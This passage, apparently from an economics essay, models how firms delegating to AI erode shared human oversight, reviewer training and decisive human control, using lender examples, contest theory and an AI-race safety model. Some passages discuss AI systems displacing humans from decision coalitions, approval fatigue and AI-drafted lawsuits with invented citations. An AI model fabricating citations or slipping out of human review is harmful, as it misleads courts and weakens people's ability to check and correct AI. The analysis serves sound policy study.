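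The best-known case, the payments firm Block, may also be the least typical. In February 2026 Block laid off nearly half its staff, and its co-founder Jack Dorsey predicted that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year. Sahm (2026), in *Jack Dorsey Is Wrong, Pro-Worker AI Is Possible*, replied that Block does not represent the tens of millions of businesses in the United States. The unemployment rate so far offers little support for Dorsey's prediction, which has about three months left to run.

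Layoff counts can overstate AI's effect on jobs, because a company may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway. They can also understate it, because they leave out jobs that were never filled. A study by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which Axios describes in *1m+ missing jobs* (2026), finds 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. It attributes the gap to missing hires and names AI as a possible cause. In the seven-firm model, a job that a firm never fills removes a wage just as a layoff does. Even if AI caused the whole gap, the missing jobs would equal less than 1% of the workforce.

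Workers' share of US income has fallen, as Fornaro and Wolf feared it would. Pay and benefits made up 49.6% of national income in the third quarter, and 2026 may be the first year below half since records began in 1929, according to *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (International Business Times, 2026). AI is only one possible reason for the decline.

Spending has held up anyway, partly because of investment. Liberty Street Economics (2026), a New York Fed publication, puts the capital spending that the major AI firms committed to in 2025 at roughly $300 billion, and finds that demand from AI has been pushing prices up, which looks like too much demand in some markets. Bivens, of the Economic Policy Institute, thinks that rising share prices have supported spending more than AI investment has, and that AI-driven spending is fragile. If so, the construction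 boom and rising share prices could be hiding a weakness that would show once either stopped, though present figures can't confirm this.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas propose a better test than layoffs alone, which is whether profits fall at the same time. Cheaper production should raise profits, so a fall during mass layoffs would be hard to explain without the externality in their model. They accept that displacement is not yet large enough for this to show, and present the trap as a weakness in the economy rather than a current crisis.

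However, their test can fail to detect the trap. At the paper's values, profits rise by 1.6% of the old wage bill when the firms automate separately. The firms forgo almost three quarters of what they could have gained, but their profits are still higher than before. Profits fall below their starting level only if ℓ is above about 0.38. Rising profits therefore do not prove that rivals have automated the right amount, for the same reason that an outsider could not tell deadlock from a prisoner's dilemma after both lenders had sacked their reviewers.

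### Lost demand is not lost oversight

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest looking for their effect in the back offices of competing financial institutions, among other places. The two lenders have such offices, but the damage in the model would come from the wages they stop paying, not from bad loans. An AI that judged every application perfectly would still cause all of that damage. Conversely, if a lender let the AI approve loans without review and moved its officers to the sales desk on the same salary, oversight would be lost but demand would not fall.

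The algebra carries over if lenders choose what share of their decisions to delegate, each further increase in that share costs more to integrate, and the damage from weaker oversight grows in proportion to total delegation. In the lender model's notation, each lender then delegates until b + r − h/n − kα reaches zero, while the joint optimum is where b − h − kα equals zero. Each lender therefore exceeds the optimal share by [r + h(1 − 1/n)]/k. The positional gain r widens this gap because each lender receives it by delegating more, but these gains cancel out across the group.

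But an economist can estimate ℓ from wages, household spending and the earnings of people who have lost their jobs, while no comparable figures exist for h. Oversight also need not fail in proportion, and a loss that came all at once could turn the lenders' problem into a stag hunt or a game of chicken. The demand model never produces either game.

The remedies differ as well. Paying displaced loan officers their full former wage would close the demand wedge but would do nothing about forged payslips. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) locate the unpriced loss in oversight. In their model, computing power keeps making it cheaper to automate a task, but checking the result still takes human time, so firms have a growing incentive to use systems whose work nobody has verified.

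## Human oversight as a shared resource

The shared oversight loss, h, has so far been a single number, but it covers several things, some of which one lender can keep to itself. When a loan officer at lender A rereads an application that A's AI has approved, A pays for the hour and gets most of the benefit. When A pays to train that officer, lender B may later hire her and benefit from the training.

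### Which parts are shared

Economists sort goods by whether an owner can keep others from using them and whether one person's use leaves less for others. A public good has neither property. A fishery open to anyone is a common-pool resource, because nobody can keep the boats out but every catch leaves fewer fish. A subscription database is a club good, because the owner can lock people out but reading it does not use it up.

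| Part of oversight | Can its owner keep others out? | Does use leave less for others? | Kind of good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output checking of a firm's own AI | Yes | Yes | Private |
| Trained reviewers | Only while they stay | Yes | Close to a common pool for the employers who train them |
| Published professional standards | No | No | Public |
| Regulators' capacity | No | Yes, once examiners run short of time | Common pool |
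| Knowledge of failures | Yes, by secrecy | No | Club good, or public once published |
| The ability to return to human decisions | Partly | Only if many firms need it at once | Mixed |

Only the published standards are fully a public good. Knowledge of failures could be one, but firms have a reason to prevent it. If A discovers that its AI misreads payslips from a certain employer, B could use the discovery without taking it away from A, but A would prefer that B keep making the mistake. Catalini and colleagues expect firms to guard records of such failures as a competitive advantage, and so to repeat errors that other firms have already found. A may therefore spend heavily on finding failures without adding to what other lenders know.

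Expert judgement can run short even where everyone agrees it is needed. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, give the example of ICLR, a machine-learning conference whose submissions rose by 59.8% between 2024 and 2025. The number of reviewers more than doubled in the first year of a rule requiring authors to review. But the rule did not cover area chairs, who weigh the reviews and help decide which papers to accept, and their average load rose from 11.6 submissions to 14.1.

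### Cheap automation and slow checking

Catalini and colleagues start from two costs. The cost of automating a task falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of checking the result depends on people:

cost of checking = wage × delay / experience

The delay is how long it takes for the truth about a result to come out, which is milliseconds for a program that won't run and years for a loan. Experience lets a reviewer see trouble without waiting that long. Suppose the wage is 50, the delay 2 and experience 10, so a check costs 10. A lender willing to pay up to 15 will check. If experience falls to 5, the check costs 20 and the lender stops, though neither the AI nor the loans have changed. (More experience does not always help. If expert wages rise faster than experience does, the best reviewers become too expensive to use.)

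Firms automate a task once the AI is cheaper than a worker, whether or not they can afford to check what it does. The verifiable share is the part of the deployed work that they can afford to check. Catalini and colleagues then define the unverified risk as:

(1 − alignment) × (1 − verifiable share) × amount deployed

Alignment here is a single score from 0 to 1 for how closely the systems follow human intent. With alignment at 0.9, a verifiable share of 0.8 and 1,000 units deployed, the risk is 0.1 × 0.2 × 1,000 = 20. If deployment triples and the verifiable share drops to 0.5, the risk rises to 150. Raising alignment to 0.95 would halve the risk to 75, still almost four times the starting level.

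The model undervalues unchecked AI work because it includes only checked work in output. For example, a loan that the borrower repays is worth the same whether or not anyone reviewed it.

### How much a firm chooses to check

In section 6.3 of their paper, Catalini and colleagues have a firm that has already decided how much AI to deploy. It sets its checking budget to minimise:

cost of checking + liability share × unverified risk

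The liability share is the part of the harm that the firm itself bears, through lawsuits, insurance premiums or a damaged reputation. A larger budget raises the verifiable share, so the firm spends until one more pound of checking saves it one pound of liability. The firm's best budget rises with the liability share and the amount deployed, and falls as alignment improves.

In an invented example, a lender's AI approves 1,000 loans with alignment at 0.9, so the harm is 100 if nobody checks them. Checking a share of the loans costs 100 times that share squared, because the lender starts with the easiest files.

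| Liability share | Loans checked | Cost of checking | Remaining harm | Total cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 25 | 50 | 75 |
| 20% | 10% | 1 | 90 | 91 |
| None | None | 0 | 100 | 100 |

If alignment improves to 0.95, a lender with full liability halves its checking to 25% of loans. The remaining harm falls from 50 to 37.5, but would have fallen to 25 if checking had stayed the same. Checking less is still worthwhile, because the lender saves more on reviewers than the extra harm costs. A lender with no liability was already checking no loans.

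The effect of deployment is less certain. In the formula, a firm that deploys more AI has more at stake and so checks a larger share, but this assumes that checking half of 2,000 loans costs no more than checking half of 1,000. If the cost doubles when the number of loans doubles, the lender in the example still checks half.

When a firm checks its AI's work, other firms also benefit, because checking produces precedents, tools and knowledge of what goes wrong. Catalini and colleagues treat this as a public good, and in their formula firms supply too little of it unless liability makes them bear the full social cost of failures. Relying on liability seems optimistic if it covers only the harm a firm's own system does. For example, a lender that must pay for its bad loans has a reason to catch them but no reason to share its methods with other lenders.

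### The pool of future reviewers

People learn to judge loan applications by processing many of them, mostly routine ones, as juniors. Catalini and colleagues call the loss of this work the "missing junior loop". In the simple version of their model, the long-run level of experience equals the amount of practice divided by the rate at which experience fades. If AI removes half the practice, experience eventually halves and every check costs twice as much. But at a fading rate of 10% a year, experience falls by only about a fifth in five years, so a lender that cut its trainees would see the savings long before the damage.

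According to one finding, employment of early-career workers in fields exposed to AI has fallen 16% relative to less exposed occupations, mainly because firms stopped hiring. This is consistent with the idea that delegation to AI reduces the supply of future human reviewers, but the figure doesn't measure how many of those juniors would have become good reviewers.

A firm that will need its juniors later may still train too few of them, because they can leave for other firms. Suppose ten lenders each decide how many juniors to train as reviewers. The first costs a lender £20,000, the second £40,000, the third £60,000 and so on, because good supervisors are scarce. A trained reviewer is worth £90,000 more than her wages to whoever employs her, but half of all reviewers leave for one of the other nine lenders. A lender therefore expects only £45,000 from each junior it trains and trains only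 two, since the third would cost £60,000. The ten lenders together would gain most if each trained four, because a reviewer is worth £90,000 to the group wherever she works.

Each lender gains 120 when all train two, and would gain 160 if all trained four. But if only one lender trained four, it would be 50 worse off than if it had trained two, while its nine rivals would gain 90 between them.

Before AI, let each junior earn back 40 of her training cost by doing routine work.

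| | Lenders choose separately | Best for the ten together |
|---|---|---|
| Juniors do useful routine work | 4 each, 40 in all | 6 each, 60 in all |
| AI does the routine work | 2 each, 20 in all | 4 each, 40 in all |

The lenders trained too few reviewers before AI arrived, and each is still two short. Automation halves the pool of reviewers. Part of that drop is reasonable because training now costs more, so the lenders would want fewer reviewers even if they decided together how many to train.

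The example also assumes that reviewers are paid less than they are worth. If competition raised their wages by the full 90, no lender would gain from hiring another's trainee, and juniors would have good reason to accept low pay while they learned, though some couldn't afford to. The wage would still not reflect the benefit of competent reviewers to borrowers and investors.

Simulated practice could replace some of the lost work, and Catalini and colleagues want governments to help fund it. They also see a limit to it, because a computer that can simulate a task perfectly can also do the task.

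Each time experienced reviewers correct an AI's work, they help to automate the next case. As a group they might do better to withhold their corrections, but a reviewer who refuses only loses the fee to another who accepts. Catalini and colleagues compare this to a prisoner's dilemma. The dilemma is among the experts, though, and their employers and customers may well gain from it.

### Skill and attention inside one firm

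Some oversight would disappear even if no firm could harm another. Gan and Gan model an organisation that bears all the harm from its errors and relies on both an automated checker and human skill. The better the checker, the less extra skill adds while the checker works, so the organisation pays for less practice. In their illustration, the organisation with the best checker keeps up no routine practice. It detects 99.3% of errors in normal times, against 86.8% at the organisation with the worst checker, but when the checker first fails, its staff detect 21.5%, against 75.0%.

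Retraining starts immediately and narrows the gap to six points within ten periods. This can be the cheapest plan for one organisation, since the checker seldom fails. But if ten lenders rent the same checker, all ten are at 21.5% at the same time when it fails. Keeping enough skill to catch half the errors during any failure would cost the organisation with the best checker about 15% more.

The closest real-world evidence that Gan and Gan cite comes from colonoscopy. After clinics introduced AI to help find adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer, doctors found them in 22.4% of the procedures they did without AI, down from 28.4% before. The study was observational, so changes in patients or effort may explain part of the drop. Some regulators already require workers to keep their skills in practice. In the United States, a nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour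 or five twelve-hour shifts a quarter to keep an active licence.

Keeping skills up also gets harder as failures become rarer, because people learn from failures. *The Institutional Window* (2026) gives the smallest share of cases that people must work on themselves to keep their skill constant:

fading rate / (learning rate × AI failure rate + fading rate)

If the learning rate is ten times the fading rate, people must work half the cases when the AI fails on 10% of them, and 91% when it fails on 1%. This paradox, that a more reliable AI requires more human work, disappears only if checking a correct answer teaches as much as diagnosing a wrong one.

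Skilled reviewers still have to make an effort. Suppose that checking an application properly costs a loan officer the equivalent of £2 in effort and catches 80% of the AI's errors. The lender can't see effort, so it pays a bonus for every loan that turns out well. If the AI errs on 10% of applications, effort raises the officer's chance of a bonus by 8 percentage points, and a £25 bonus is just enough to make the effort worthwhile. If the AI errs on 1%, effort adds only 0.8 points, and the bonus has to be £250. The lender then pays that bonus on nearly every loan, because most would have turned out well without the check.

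If a bad loan costs £10,000 and the AI has a 1% error rate, a loan officer's check is worth £80 to the lender and takes £2 worth of effort. Yet the lender would have to pay almost £250 to get the officer to check, unless it could deduct most of that from the officer's salary. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon (2025) call this the human-AI contracting paradox. According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a rational manager may respond by delaying the AI, by trusting it and accepting occasional failures, or by choosing a less reliable system that keeps people alert.

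*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves a more general version. If pay depends only on the accuracy of the final result, the cost of sustaining any effort grows without limit as the AI's errors approach zero. A lender could avoid this problem by slipping forged applications in among the real ones and paying a bonus for each one caught. If 5% of files were planted, a bonus of £50 would be enough, at an average cost of £2 a file.

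Pay only partly explains how much effort people put into oversight. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people put in less effort when they saw confident AI predictions. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews similar findings and describes "approval fatigue", in which users approve so many of an agent's requests that they stop reading them.

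A lender with no rivals would have all these problems. In the lender model, they mostly raise b, the private gain from delegating, because a lender that stops reviewing saves both the reviewers' basic wages and the cost of keeping them skilled and alert.

### Shared standards of knowledge

Unchecked work also damages the work of people who check theirs. An analyst who builds on colleagues' reports inherits their mistakes, and few people can re-examine everything they read. Hila models the benefit of delegating as the quality of the result divided by the effort it took, plus a gain that grows with the number of other people who delegate. Once enough people delegate, quality falls because errors spread and people lose the ability to spot them. The lock-in described earlier can persist even then, because the effort saved may outweigh the lost quality.

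The formula describes only the people who delegate, so it cannot show that they would all be better off checking. That conclusion comes from the prisoner's dilemma payoffs, which Hila assumes. Hila also considers it plausible that a stubborn minority of careful users may instead keep the rest from abandoning checks altogether, or that institutions may impose rules on disclosing AI use and recording where claims came from. Hila treats such rules in a small group as a coordination game much like the stag hunt.

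A model described by MIT produces a similar result through learning. In the model, people who get good answers from an AI put less effort into finding things out, and that effort builds general knowledge, which is a public good. Moderately accurate AI can leave people better off, but very accurate AI leaves them worse off because the loss of general knowledge outweighs the benefit of better answers. The decline in general knowledge can have a tipping point.

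### Who can still decide

A lender that has delegated decisions to AI may later want to return them to humans. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) offers a way to track whether it could, using social choice theory, the mathematics of group decisions. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle the outcome by agreeing, and minimal if losing any one member would end that power. The paper proposes measuring how decisive coalitions are distributed, how small the minimal ones are and who belongs to them.

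Take a loan committee of three that decides by majority, so that any two members form a minimal decisive coalition.

| Committee | Minimal coalitions of people only | Mixed | AI only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three officers | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Two officers and one AI | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| One officer and two AIs | 0 | 2 | 1 |

With two AIs on the committee, the remaining officer now needs an AI's agreement to approve or refuse a loan, while the AIs can do either without her. The end state in the model is a single minimal coalition that decides everything. One human manager who makes the final decision on every loan would also be such a coalition, so who is in the coalition matters as much as its size.

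In this model, people can lose power when they leave the deciding group, when AI systems join it, or when an AI controls which options reach it. The last is easy to miss. If an AI rejects four fifths of applications before three officers vote on the rest, the first row of the table still describes the committee. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux suggests watching plainer signs, such as how often people override an AI's recommendation and how long they have to decide.

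Moon and Boudreaux also recommend that organisations test whether they could restore human decisions. A lender that passes such a test alone might still fail when it has to restore them. It can hire reviewers from the other lenders if it is the only one that needs them, but if all ten need them in the same month, perhaps because their shared vendor's system has failed, they will be bidding for the same 20 people.

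### Firms that sell reliability

An obvious reply is that many firms sell reliability. A lender bears most of the loss on its own bad loans, and investors should charge less to a lender known to be careful. Catalini and colleagues partly agree. They expect checking to become one of a firm's best defences against competitors, and software companies to start selling guaranteed results, with compensation when the AI gets it wrong.

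The prediction that firms without liability cut checking to the minimum comes from the shortened formula given above. In the full formula, the firm's revenue also depends on the verifiable share, so a firm with no liability would still check if customers paid enough for checked work.

For the market to reward careful oversight, customers would have to be able to tell which firms practice it. Hila recalls an argument by the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom that buyers assume the worst of a seller who discloses nothing. The best sellers therefore disclose, then the next best, until only the worst stay silent. This works when buyers can verify the disclosures, but Hila doubts that it carries over to AI. Fluent and confident output looks reliable whether or not it is, and a vendor may find it cheaper to make output look reliable than to make it reliable. In lending, it can take years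 for defaults to expose a careless lender. Preserved human skill might serve as a signal instead. Gan and Gan describe work by Bauer in which fallback skill, combined with liability, shows customers that an expert is competent.

The more of h these private reasons apply to, the more they weaken the dilemma, and they apply most strongly to a firm's own checking. A lender with a reputation to protect will review its loans, but it will also keep its failure records secret and hire good reviewers, including from its rivals. Suppose reputation raises a reviewer's value from 90 to 130 in the ten-lender example. Each lender now trains three juniors instead of two, so the pool grows from 20 to 30. But the number that would be best for the ten lenders together rises from 40 to 60, so the shortfall grows from 20 reviewers to 30.

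## Gains that cancel when every rival delegates

A lender known for careful lending can borrow more cheaply than less careful rivals. If all ten lenders became equally careful, investors might trust the whole market more, but no lender would have an edge. Similarly, the advantage of approving loans faster than rivals disappears when all of them speed up equally. When a reward depends on rank and everyone improves by the same amount, the ranking stays the same even though everyone has spent money or effort to improve.

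The economist Fred Hirsch called such rewards positional goods in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). He compared the people who pursue them to a crowd at a parade, where one person on tiptoe sees better but nobody does once everyone stands on tiptoe.

Frank (2005), in *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses*, writes that most people would rather have a 3,000-square-foot house where others have 2,000 than a 4,000-square-foot house where others have 6,000. But most would rather have four weeks' holiday where others have six than two weeks where others have one. Housing is therefore more positional than holidays, meaning that its value depends more on what others have, and Frank expects people to buy too much of it and take too little time off.

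He finds the same structure in an arms race. Two rival countries spend more and more on weapons and less on domestic consumption, and neither becomes safer. They do this because falling behind in weapons is worse than falling behind in consumption. If rank mattered equally in both, the attraction of having more weapons than the rival would exactly offset the drawback of consuming less, and there would be no race.

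Lenders face a similar imbalance. A lender that moves money from review to speed compares better with its rivals on speed, which borrowers can check in an afternoon, but worse on the quality of its review, which hardly anybody can see.

In *Are Positional Externalities Different?*, Frank argues that many positional losses can't be dismissed as envy because they are large economic costs to people who are ill-equipped to avoid them. A slow lender's loss of customers is one such cost.

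### A contest for a fixed prize

Economists model competition for rank as a contest. Suppose two sides compete for a prize worth V, and each side's chance of winning is its share of total effort. If one side spends x and the other spends y, the first expects:

V × x/(x + y) − x

Suppose two sides compete for a prize worth V pounds, and one spends x pounds while the other spends y. Spending one more pound raises the first side's expected winnings by Vy/(x + y)², so it stops when this gain equals one pound. If both sides spend the same amount, the condition becomes V/(4x) = 1, and each spends V/4. Together they spend half the value of the prize, and each has the same even chance of winning as if neither had spent anything.

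Corchón, in *The theory of contests*, gives the general result. Each of n equal rivals spends V(n − 1)/n², so together they spend V(n − 1)/n. With a prize of 100, this gives:

| Rivals | Each spends | All spend together | Each expects to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 5 | 16 | 80 | 4 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 |

If AI makes every pound spent three times as effective for both sides, the first side's chance of winning is 3x/(3x + 3y), which is still x/(x + y). An extra pound also raises that chance by as much as before, so each side still spends V/4. Two litigants, for example, would exchange three times as many pages of argument, with the same legal fees and the same odds of winning.

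If the AI also makes mistakes, both sides are worse off. Let its errors cost each side that uses it 5 on average, and let each side see whether the other has AI before deciding how much to spend. Corchón's formulas for rivals with unequal costs then give these payoffs:

| | Rival does without AI | Rival uses AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Side does without AI** | 25, 25 | 6.25, 51.25 |
| **Side uses AI** | 51.25, 6.25 | 20, 20 |

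A side that uses AI alone wins three times out of four. Using AI is the dominant strategy, but when both sides use it, each ends up 5 worse off than if neither had. The game remains a prisoner's dilemma as long as the errors cost less than 18.75. Between 18.75 and 31.25, it becomes a game of chicken, in which each side does better using AI only if the other does not. Above 31.25, neither side would use AI, whatever the other did.

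The odds might change if AI helped some kinds of effort more than others. *Performance Manipulation* (2026) models contests that reward both creative effort, which requires private expertise, and mechanistic effort, such as searching data until a result looks statistically significant. AI makes mechanistic effort more productive, which gives contestants a reason to do more of it. AI could also make winning depend more on effort and less on luck. In Corchón's formula, total spending would then rise even if the odds stayed the same.

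The share of the prize that rivals use up also depends on the contest's rules. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) examines a tug-of-war, which a side wins by getting a set number of rounds ahead. Total effort stays below the prize's value by at least a fixed proportion, however large the required lead, because falling behind discourages further effort. If a side must instead win many rounds in a row, total effort can come arbitrarily close to the prize's full value. People may spend more than such theories predict. *Evolutionary equilibrium in contests* notes that participants did so in many laboratory experiments.

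### More productive AI and the market-share gain

In the baseline model of *The AI Layoff Trap*, AI is cheaper than a worker but produces the same amount. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas extend the model so that an automated task produces φ units of output and a human task produces one. A firm that automates a fraction α of its tasks then produces 1 + (φ − 1)α units per task. At any given level of automation, customers spend a fixed total, which the sector's firms divide in proportion to their output.

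A firm that automates more than its rivals therefore expects to take some of their sales. Let R be a firm's revenue per task when all the firms choose the same rate. Each firm automates until the cost of integrating another task equals its benefit:

kα = s − ℓ/N + R(φ − 1)(1 − 1/N)/[1 + (φ − 1)α]

The first two terms on the right are the saving on labour and the firm's own share of the lost demand, as before. The last term, the market-share gain, is zero when φ is 1. When AI produces more than a worker, this term is positive, so every firm chooses a higher rate than in the baseline.

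But all the firms expand together, so each still has one seventh of the sector's output and revenue, and the market-share gains cancel. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas call this a Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place. The automation rate that maximises joint profit does not change, because extra output lowers the price in proportion and leaves total revenue unchanged. The over-automation wedge therefore widens as AI becomes more productive.

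Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas prove the direction of this effect. The seven firms from the earlier example can illustrate how large it could be, assuming their revenue starts 20% above their wage bill. The joint optimum is 35% throughout.

| Output of an automated task | Rate chosen separately | Wedge, in percentage points | Change in profit, as % of old wage bill | Change in sector's output | Change in price |
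|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as a worker's | 65% | 30 | +1.6 | 0 | −19% |
| 10% more | 73% | 38 | −0.9 | +7% | −26% |
| 25% more | 81% | 46 | −4.6 | +20% | −37% |
| 50% more | 91% | 56 | −9.5 | +45% | −50% |

If the AI produces just 10% more than a worker, the firms' small gain becomes a loss. Firms could then recognize the trap from their falling profits, which they cannot do in the baseline because profits rise slightly.

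The last two columns show what customers gain, which the paper's money-based welfare measure understates. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas therefore do not claim that more productive AI makes society worse off overall. A planner who counted the goods would probably want more automation as φ rose, so the fixed 35% rate is a poor target for anyone but the owners.

Complete cancellation also depends on customers spending the same total whatever the price. If cheaper goods drew spending away from other sectors, the seven firms would keep part of the gain, though firms in those other sectors might lose sales. Competition over quantities could also weaken the race. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas note that a firm with a larger market share also bears more of the demand loss it causes, but they do not work out the net effect.

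### When the gains do not cancel

Delegation can make the prize larger. If AI raises the prize in the two-sided contest from 100 to 140, each side's spending rises from 25 to 35, and so does its expected gain after spending. The two sides use up half of the increase by competing harder, but both still gain as long as each loses less than 10 to AI errors. Research may work like this, since a better drug is worth more whichever company finds it.

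Buyers may benefit even if the competitors do not. When two rival lenders both approve loans in minutes, neither wins customers from the other, but borrowers still get their money sooner. The lenders may therefore be in a prisoner's dilemma that borrowers would not want them to escape, unless the loss of oversight harms borrowers more than the speed helps them.

Rivals also seldom adopt AI at the same time. If the two sides in the payoff table compete once a year and one adopts AI a year before the other, the early adopter gains 26.25 in that first year and the late adopter loses 18.75. Once both have AI, each loses 5 a year, so the early adopter's gain is offset after just over five more years.

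Corchón's results imply that if AI doubles the effectiveness of two out of three contestants, the third does best to spend nothing and drop out. The gains will cancel once every rival delegates, but a lender that is late to adopt AI can be driven out before then.

A large lead also makes restraint harder to agree on. Suppose the sides could call off the contest and take half the prize each, worth 50. If its AI makes no errors, a side whose effort is more than about 2.4 times as effective as its rival's expects more than 50 from competing, so it would refuse the truce unless the other side compensated it. *Cardinal Sins?* finds a similar obstacle in competition for social status, where the level of spending that is best for the group as a whole can leave the rich worse off than competing would.

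### Sorting activities by how positional they are

No single study measures the positional share of the gain in all the activities below, so their order is a judgement.

| Activity | Positional share of the gain | What is left when all sides improve equally |
|---|---|---|
| Trading speed | Nearly all, once trades take a fraction of a second | Slightly more up-to-date prices |
| Military decision speed | Most | Faster defence against enemies who have not kept up |
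| Litigation | Most, when both sides can already argue their case | Access to court for people who cannot afford a lawyer |
| Advertising | Depends on the advertisement | Information about products and prices |
| Medical diagnosis | Little | Earlier treatment |

In financial trading, the first trader to act on a price gap between two markets takes the profit. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, studied gaps between share-index futures in Chicago and a matching fund in New York. Traders spent heavily on speed, and the median duration of these gaps fell from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 milliseconds in 2011, but the typical profit from each gap hardly changed.

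Competition for military speed has the same structure as Frank's arms race, but its errors are more dangerous. If both sides react faster, neither gains an advantage, and both have less time to recognise a false alarm. RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong et al., 2020) describes a war game in which the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. One war game is weak evidence of how often this would happen.

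The evidence on litigation is more direct. Ashenfelter, Bloom and Dahl (2013), in *Lawyers as Agents of the Devil in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, studied wage disputes in New Jersey that went to final-offer arbitration, where the arbitrator must choose one side's proposal. Each side had a strong incentive to hire a lawyer, but both were worse off when both did. Over time nearly everyone hired one, although an agreement not to would have been cheaper and apparently would not have changed the outcomes. Early on, lawyers may have helped by moderating their clients' biases. The delegates were human, so the study provides no evidence about AI errors, but it is a rare test for the dilemma in real disputes.

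AI has also brought new people into court. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, finds that the share of federal civil plaintiffs without a lawyer rose from 11.33% before generative AI became widely available to 16.94% afterwards. For someone who could not otherwise have sued, access to court is more than a positional gain. But Cohen-Sasson finds no evidence that plaintiffs without a lawyer now win more often. Courts were also more likely to dismiss complaints that showed signs of AI drafting, though those may have been weaker cases.

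Errors in AI-generated lawsuits are already reaching the opposing side. Lawyers quoted in *A surge of AI-generated lawsuits is causing servicers pain* (Lee, 2026) describe invented citations in suits against mortgage servicers, the companies that collect loan payments. Somebody has to look up each citation to discover that it does not exist. The volume may be large. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* reports that Stanford researchers found signs of AI use in more than a third of this year's civil suits in two California counties, excluding debt collection cases.

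Advertising is harder to classify. In Corchón's example, two political parties buy advertisements to win the same office. Only one can win, so if AI doubles the effect of both campaigns, neither party gains. But when shops advertise, customers gain if the advertisements tell them where to find a lower price. Lee Benham (1972), in *The Effect of Advertising on the Price of Eyeglasses*, found that glasses cost more in American states that restricted advertising for them. Buyers there would have gained from more advertising, even if the opticians' efforts to win customers from each other had cancelled out.

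Medical diagnosis is the least positional of the five, because finding one patient's cancer does not make another's harder to find. In MASAI, a Swedish breast-screening trial of more than 100,000 women, radiologists supported by AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard screening, according to results published in 2025. They also had 44% less reading to do. These gains would remain if every clinic adopted the system. Doctors might still lose skill, as they seem to have done in the colonoscopy study, but a clinic would face that problem even if it had no rivals.

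## Many players and the effect of one player's restraint

Most of the contests above are between two rivals. When more rivals share a loss, each bears a smaller part of the damage it causes.

With b = 2 and r = 3, two lenders face a prisoner's dilemma when the shared oversight loss h is between 2 and 10. The upper limit is n(b + r), so for ten lenders the range is 2 to 50. If h = 12, each of two lenders would bear 6 of the damage from its own switch, which is more than the 5 it would gain, so both keep their reviewers. With ten lenders, each would bear only 1.2, so all ten drop their reviewers and each ends up 10 worse off.

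This calculation keeps h the same as the number of lenders grows, as if the same market were divided among more of them. New lenders might instead bring new damage, so that each one that delegates reduces every lender's payoff by a fixed amount d. Delegating is then dominant whenever d is below b + r, however many lenders there are, so an extra rival doesn't strengthen anyone's incentive to delegate. But mutual delegation leaves them all worse off than if none had delegated once nd exceeds b, which means d above 0.2 for ten lenders and above 1 for two. Under either assumption, the dilemma arises in more cases as the number of lenders rises.

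Olson called a group privileged if at least one member gains enough from a common good to provide it alone. Ten equal lenders form a privileged group only if h exceeds 50, but real lenders are unequal. Suppose h, the total damage from one lender's switch, is 12, and one lender bears half of any damage because it depends heavily on the region's investors. That lender would gain 5 and lose 6 by dropping its reviewers, so it would keep them whatever the other nine did.

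### More teams in a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of how the number of teams affects a race to develop AI. Each of n teams has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 in a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works, where e is the level of enmity between teams. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

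Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning is worth s × e more than watching another team succeed. The cut also adds ε of risk in the one case in n where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the added risk balance at a safety level of s = µ/(en). With more rivals, a team's own safety is less likely to matter, so the team cuts it further.

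Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster when µ is 1, meaning that even the weakest team could catch up with the strongest by giving up all its safety.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

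Halving enmity lowers the risk in every row, and the risk is lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners when it is weak, so adding teams can reduce the risk by making a weak winner less likely. With µ at 6 and enmity at 0.5, the risk is 2.1% for two such teams and 0.5% for five. But ignorance is not always safer. *Information Hazards in AI Races* cites work in which a team that overestimates its rival invests too much in capability, and one that learns it is far behind gives up.

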